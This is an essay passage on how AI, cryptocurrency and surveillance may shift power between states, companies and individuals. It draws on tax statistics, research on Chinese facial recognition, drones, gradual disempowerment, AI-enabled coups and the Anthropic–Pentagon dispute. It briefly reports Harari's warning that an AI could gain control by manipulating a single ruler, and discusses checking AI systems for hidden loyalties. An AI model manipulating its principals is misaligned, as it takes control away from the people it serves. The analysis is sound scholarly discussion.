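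Buterin questioned the emphasis on a founder and whether network states would serve anyone but the rich. Srinivasan responds to the first concern by saying that unhappy members can leave. But leaving a community, like leaving a country, is hard once members have homes and friends there, so this is a weak check on a founder. Buterin was more willing to accept a strong founder at the beginning if control later passed to the members. As for serving only the rich, $1,500 a month is cheap for a professional from San Francisco but out of reach for most of the world, and the people most in need of a better government are often the least able to pay for one.

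AI played almost no part in what happened in Malaysia or Honduras. Many of the Network School's guests worked in technology, and Kazakhstan wants its help with AI, but a city council closed the first campus over licences. The law behind Próspera dates from 2013, long before today's models. Neither case therefore shows much about how AI will affect territorial exit. AI might let a small community run courts, accounts and public services with very few staff, which could make many more such projects affordable. But the Network School's campus closed and Próspera's charter was voided because governments withdrew their permission, and cheaper administration would not have changed that.

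### Taxes since 1997

Money is easier to move than a town, and it was the stronger half of the argument in *The Sovereign Individual*. The book forecast that governments' capacity to tax would fall by 50 to 70 percent. In 1997, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, collected on average about 32 or 33 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in tax. If the forecast had come true, they would now collect between 10 and 16 percent. The OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* puts the average for 2024 at 34.1 percent, the highest on record.

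Governments did compete for mobile companies, so one part of the theory has held up better than the overall average suggests. The average official corporate tax rate across the countries the OECD tracks fell from about 28 percent in 2000 to about 21 percent in the early 2020s. Ireland went furthest among rich countries, and its tax take fell from above 30 percent of GDP in the late 1990s to about 22 percent. But much of that fall happened because multinationals booked profits in Ireland, which inflated its GDP, and Irish corporate tax receipts rose sharply. A nation-state with a low rate won this competition, and ordinary residents were no more able than before to choose their own tax bill.

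A stable total could also hide a change in who pays. The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, found in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that billionaires pay very little personal tax relative to their wealth, often by holding it through companies, which they can do legally and without leaving home. It also found that illegal evasion through offshore accounts had fallen to about a third of its former level in under ten years, after governments began to exchange bank data automatically. For bank accounts, at least, computers have mostly helped tax offices, whereas Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected computers to hide money from them.

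### Finding and seizing crypto

Cryptocurrency was supposed to close that gap, because a person can hold it without a bank. The OECD's answer is the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework, which extends the exchange of bank data to crypto. It works in four steps:

1. An exchange or broker asks each customer for a name, address, country of tax residence and tax number.
2. It adds up what the customer bought, sold and transferred during the year, for each type of crypto-asset.
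3. It reports those totals to the tax authority where it is based.
4. That authority sends them to the country where the customer lives.

Several dozen countries, including Britain and most of the European Union, began collecting data in January 2026 and are due to exchange it in 2027. Other financial centres plan to follow.

The framework covers companies, not the blockchain. Someone who keeps coins in a private wallet and trades directly with other people may never appear in a report. But anyone who wants to buy a house or draw an income from a large holding will usually need an exchange. Exchanges must also report the total each customer sends to private wallets, so a tax office can question someone who has moved half a million dollars to one. The main way to avoid reporting is to live in a country that does not take part, which still leaves the holder dependent on a government's policy.

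Governments can also take the coins. In 2016 a hacker stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex. Because every Bitcoin transaction is public, investigators could follow the coins through thousands of transfers over several years. They traced some of them to accounts belonging to a New York couple, Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather Morgan, and obtained a warrant to search Lichtenstein's online storage. There they found an encrypted file listing about 2,000 Bitcoin addresses with their private keys, the secret numbers that let a holder spend the coins. Agents decrypted the file and used the keys to move the coins. In February 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized more than 94,000 bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion.

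The weak points in this case were a cloud account subject to American warrants and a suspect who lived in Manhattan. Nobody had to break Bitcoin's cryptography. Someone who kept the key offline and lived in a country that refuses to cooperate with the United States would be much harder to rob or tax. This is a real way to get beyond a state's reach, but it is available mainly to people willing to arrange their lives around it, and they would still have to trust that the cryptography is sound.

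### AI and the ciphers

Srinivasan's claim that cryptography sets a provable limit on AI concerns the mathematics behind Bitcoin keys. A Bitcoin holder picks a secret number *k*, and the software computes a public key *Q* = *kG*, where *G* is a fixed, publicly known point on a curve. Computing *Q* from *k* takes a fraction of a second. A thief who could work out *k* from *Q* could spend the coins, but with the best publicly known methods, ordinary computers would need far longer than the age of the universe to do it.

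Nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible. Such a proof would also settle P versus NP, the famous open question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Srinivasan could still have been right in practice, since human cryptographers had looked for a faster method for decades without finding one.

Unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses that undercut that practical defence. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) reported that each had found them separately. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

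The companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures that protect Bitcoin, or how much computing an attack would take. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. If they are right about those standards, people can keep their secrets from AI by changing ciphers, and Srinivasan's claim holds in a weaker form: cryptography limits AI as long as people replace each cipher before someone breaks it.

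Replacing ciphers is harder for a decentralized currency than for a company. Anthropic and OpenAI each decided to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027. Bitcoin has no chief executive to order this, so developers, exchanges and the people who run the network would have to agree on a change. Each holder would then have to move their coins. Coins whose owners have died or lost their keys would remain protected only by the old signatures.

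The companies told the US government about the weaknesses before they told the public. That was a sensible way to protect hospitals and banks, but it gave the government a head start over everyone who relies on cryptography to keep their money out of a state's reach.

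## Does AI make governments stronger or weaker?

A government that learns early that a cipher is broken benefits only until everyone has replaced the cipher. AI could give governments a more lasting advantage by helping them use the information they already collect.

### Information at the centre

In "Why Technology Favors Tyranny", a 2018 essay in *The Atlantic*, Yuval Noah Harari treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates them in one place. In the twentieth century, no central office could process all the information it received fast enough to make good decisions. Harari gives this as one reason the Soviet Union fell behind the United States.

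Machine learning could reverse this, because algorithms usually improve with more data. A government that ignored privacy and put a billion people's DNA and medical records into one database might develop better medicine than a country that kept those records separate. Thiel's claim about AI and central planning relies on the same idea.

In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace doubt that more data would give a dictator a more accurate picture of what people think. Elections and open debate tell democratic leaders when a policy is failing. Autocrats suppress that feedback, so they are drawn to software that is meant to reveal public opinion without it. But people who fear punishment hide their opinions, and a model trained on what they write learns the opinions they pretend to hold. Farrell and colleagues expect AI to divide democracies further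 and to give autocracies a false consensus.

Suppose a ministry uses an AI model to read social media and identify unpopular local officials. In the district with the harshest official, people have learned not to complain, so the model rates him as popular and the ministry promotes him. Other officials copy his methods, and the next year's data contain even fewer complaints. More computing power would not help, because the model can't read complaints that people never post.

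*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* presents an economic model in which repression makes losing power more dangerous for a dictator, so he chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence and makes worse decisions. Software could help by showing him what his subordinates are afraid to say, but they would probably choose the data and present the results. Harari warns in *Nexus* (2024) that where one person makes all the decisions, an AI has to manipulate only that person to gain control.

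These objections are strong when a government wants to know what people think, but much weaker when it wants to know where they are. A camera can identify someone at a protest whether or not they are honest about their views. So a government could badly misjudge what its citizens think and still be very good at stopping them from organizing.

### Facial recognition in China

The best evidence that surveillance AI strengthens governments comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. After unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, its police and other security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI. After unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally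 varies), purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations the next quarter.

It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because places with more unrest buy more AI, and a simple comparison could make AI look as if it caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. They tested whether protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought a lot of police AI than in those that had bought little. One standard deviation more AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect, which makes it less likely that the result reflects better-run local governments.

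Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, but cameras combined with facial recognition cut the weather's effect on unrest by about half. This fits Harari's argument, because the cameras supplied information that was of little use until software could process it. Police forces that bought AI hired fewer officers the following year, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

The size of the effect is uncertain. With all the study's controls included, the reduction from AI alone is about 28 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 2 to 54 percent. Beraja and colleagues also do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Still, the effect may grow, because the contracts helped the industry as well as the police. Companies that won a security contract after local unrest were producing about 49 percent more software two years later and became three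 times as likely to start exporting.

The data end before today's language models, which can recognize faces and also read messages and records. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts with suspected links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal for software that would compare travel bookings with police records and give early warning of movements by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The request suggests that some officials want such a system, but it doesn't show that anyone built it or that it would work.

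### Drones and territory

Police cameras are useful only where the police are in control. Stephen Sims argues in *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* (The New Atlantis, 2026) that cheap drones guided by AI will make that control harder to keep. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine hit bombers as far away as Siberia with drones it had smuggled into Russia in cargo trucks. It had trained the drones on photographs of a bomber in a museum. Twelve days later, Israel used drones launched from inside Iran to destroy radar and missile sites just before its air attack.

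Large countries could once assume that bases and power stations far from the border were fairly safe. Sims expects rebels, terrorists and other small groups to threaten these sites with similar weapons. In fragile states, governments could lose the ability to protect people, and warlords or companies might take over. He compares this to the Hudson's Bay Company, which governed large parts of North America for the British Empire and raised its own militias.

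Sims expects strong states to survive by becoming more intrusive. They would track everyone inside their borders, scan communications and try to detect discontent before it turned into violence. He agrees with liberals and libertarians that this would be a technological police state, but thinks some version of it may be necessary to keep order.

In megapolitical terms, drones make violence profitable on a smaller scale, which Davidson and Rees-Mogg thought would weaken large states. But in Sims's account, the people who benefit are those who are good at violence. A programmer with savings in Bitcoin would still need protection, and might get it on worse terms from a warlord than from a government.

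However, Sims's examples are weak evidence about what small groups can do, because states carried out both attacks. Ukraine's president said his country's operation took more than 18 months to prepare. The drones were cheap, but the operation also required expensive intelligence, smuggling and planning. AI may eventually make those cheaper too, and a terrorist group can do serious damage with a much simpler attack. But a group that can damage a power station is still far from being able to replace the government that runs it.

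### Too strong or too weak

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, explain how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could push countries in either direction. They define AGI as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They borrow the term "narrow corridor" from Acemoglu and the economist James Robinson. Freedom survives in the corridor because the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. On one side is a "despotic Leviathan", which crushes society, and on the other is an "absent Leviathan", which cannot protect anyone's rights.

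AI could make a state too strong by making enforcement almost perfect. Many laws are tolerable only because officials overlook minor breaches. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla, which had to recall driving software in 2022 because it rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do the same and rarely get a ticket, but the police could fine them every time if AI monitored every camera.

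AI could also make a state too weak by helping people hide from it. AI could design complicated financial structures or create false identities, and billions of AI agents could generate more activity than officials can follow. Bullock and colleagues call this a "legibility arms race". "Legibility" is the political scientist James C. Scott's word for how easily a government can see and understand what people do.

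Taxation is one area where AI might help governments more than the people trying to escape their control. The US tax agency audits many low-income workers who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for its old software to check. Better AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich, who are the most likely to try to leave. The rich can also use AI to hide their arrangements, but those arrangements would have to stay hidden from every later model, because a tax office can re-examine old records.

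Information alone is not enough, though. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which a model correctly identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up slowly and inconsistently, because it had no clear procedure for acting on the results.

The corridor is more useful for describing the dangers than for predicting which one will happen. Bullock and colleagues do not estimate which force is stronger, so their account is consistent with either a police state or a collapsed state. A country could also have elements of both, if its government could detect minor offences such as unpaid parking fines but could not trace the wealth of billionaires.

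### When a state no longer needs its workers

A government can become stronger without doing more for its citizens. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) call one version of this problem the intelligence curse. They compare AI to oil, which can make a government rich without a productive population. Governments that tax workers have a reason to pay for schools, roads and fair courts, because these raise people's incomes. That reason is weaker for a government that taxes AI companies instead.

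A hypothetical state collects 100 units of revenue, 50 of them from taxes on wages. A general strike threatens those 50 units, so the government has to take it seriously. Automation then reduces wage taxes to 5 units, and taxes on AI companies replace the lost 45. The same strike now threatens only 5 units.

Education also becomes a worse investment for the government. Suppose a training programme costs 2 units and raises wages, and the tax on them, by 10 percent. When wage taxes brought in 50 units, the programme added 5, but now that they bring in only 5, it adds half a unit and loses money.

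AI poses a serious problem for Davidson and Rees-Mogg's theory that governments will compete for mobile professionals. If AI can do their work more cheaply, governments have less reason to want them, and a threat to leave loses much of its force. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) suggests that AI companies might gain the power workers lose. He describes an unlikely but catastrophic scenario in which a few of these companies could carry out "the equivalent of national strikes" by cutting countries off from software they depend on.

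But governments care about more than revenue. Pensioners pay little tax on wages, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because pensioners vote. Norway has oil and still treats its citizens well, with a national fund worth over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine accept this example but point out that Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil.

Dictatorships also differ in how well they provide for their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that surveillance and autonomous weapons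 could remove that threat, which is one reason the evidence from China matters.

One reader on the forum LessWrong objects that the scenario in *The Intelligence Curse* requires AI that can do every job but is somehow not dangerous in other ways. Drago and Laine do offer a way to test their argument. If they are right, they expect rich countries to depend increasingly on AI companies for revenue, as Saudi Arabia depends on oil. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

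Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, even if nobody plans it and no AI rebels. The economy, culture and government serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, audiences and officials. As AI takes over those roles, people lose influence in each system, and a loss in one can lead to losses in others. For example, companies that depend less on human workers could use their wealth to change the law, which could make it easier to replace more workers.

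*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ordinary citizens could lose power this way but argues that their leaders probably would not. If AI systems do what their owners want, it is hard to see why the people running powerful governments and AI companies would lose control. This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would be disempowered, but it does not show that people outside those governments and companies would keep their power.

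*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* argues that giving everyone a personal AI would help only a little, because states and corporations also pursue goals of their own. Personal AI for everyone is close to what advocates of decentralized AI want. In the paper's example, individuals have 60 percent of the influence, and corporations and states have 20 percent each. As with falling AI prices, help that reached all three equally would leave those shares unchanged. Individuals would gain most if their AI honestly warned them about what institutions were doing, early enough for voters to stop it.

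### Soldiers who cannot refuse

Power could also change hands suddenly. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could let a small group seize a state. Like Buterin, they worry that AI could replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

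The group could come from a government, an army or an AI company. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want AI systems that refuse to help anyone take power illegally, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and rules that prevent a few people from having sole access to the most capable models.

Armies still consist mostly of people, and generals have good reasons not to buy weapons that a president could turn on them, so a coup carried out with automated weapons is unlikely in the near future. But a country that fears its rivals may automate its forces anyway, and it could gradually lose the protection of having soldiers who can refuse orders, without ever deciding to give it up.

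### Who controls the AI companies

All these arguments assume that governments will be able to use the best AI, but private companies build it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the technology would matter too much militarily to leave to start-ups, and that companies could not protect it from foreign spies. In Carvalho's similar scenario, AI companies become public-private partnerships inside the security state. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that existing US law seems sufficient for the government to take control.

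As of December 2026, private companies still build the frontier models. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, so he could still be right. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has shown how much pressure the US government can apply without owning a lab.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could also cost it business with military contractors, and Anthropic sued.

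On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked these measures. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic illegally for criticizing it in public, and noted that the Pentagon could simply have stopped using Claude. But on April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case. The court gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers during a conflict than to one company's financial losses.

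The government could therefore do a lot of damage to Anthropic, but it did not get the company to drop its two restrictions before the case reached court. Anthropic relied on American judges, who are part of the same state, and did not try to leave the country. A company in a country without independent courts would have had much less protection.

The Pentagon also had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's statement, though it said its contract ruled out the same two uses. Srinivasan expects competition among AI companies to decentralize power, but here competition made it easier for the government to replace a company that had refused its terms.
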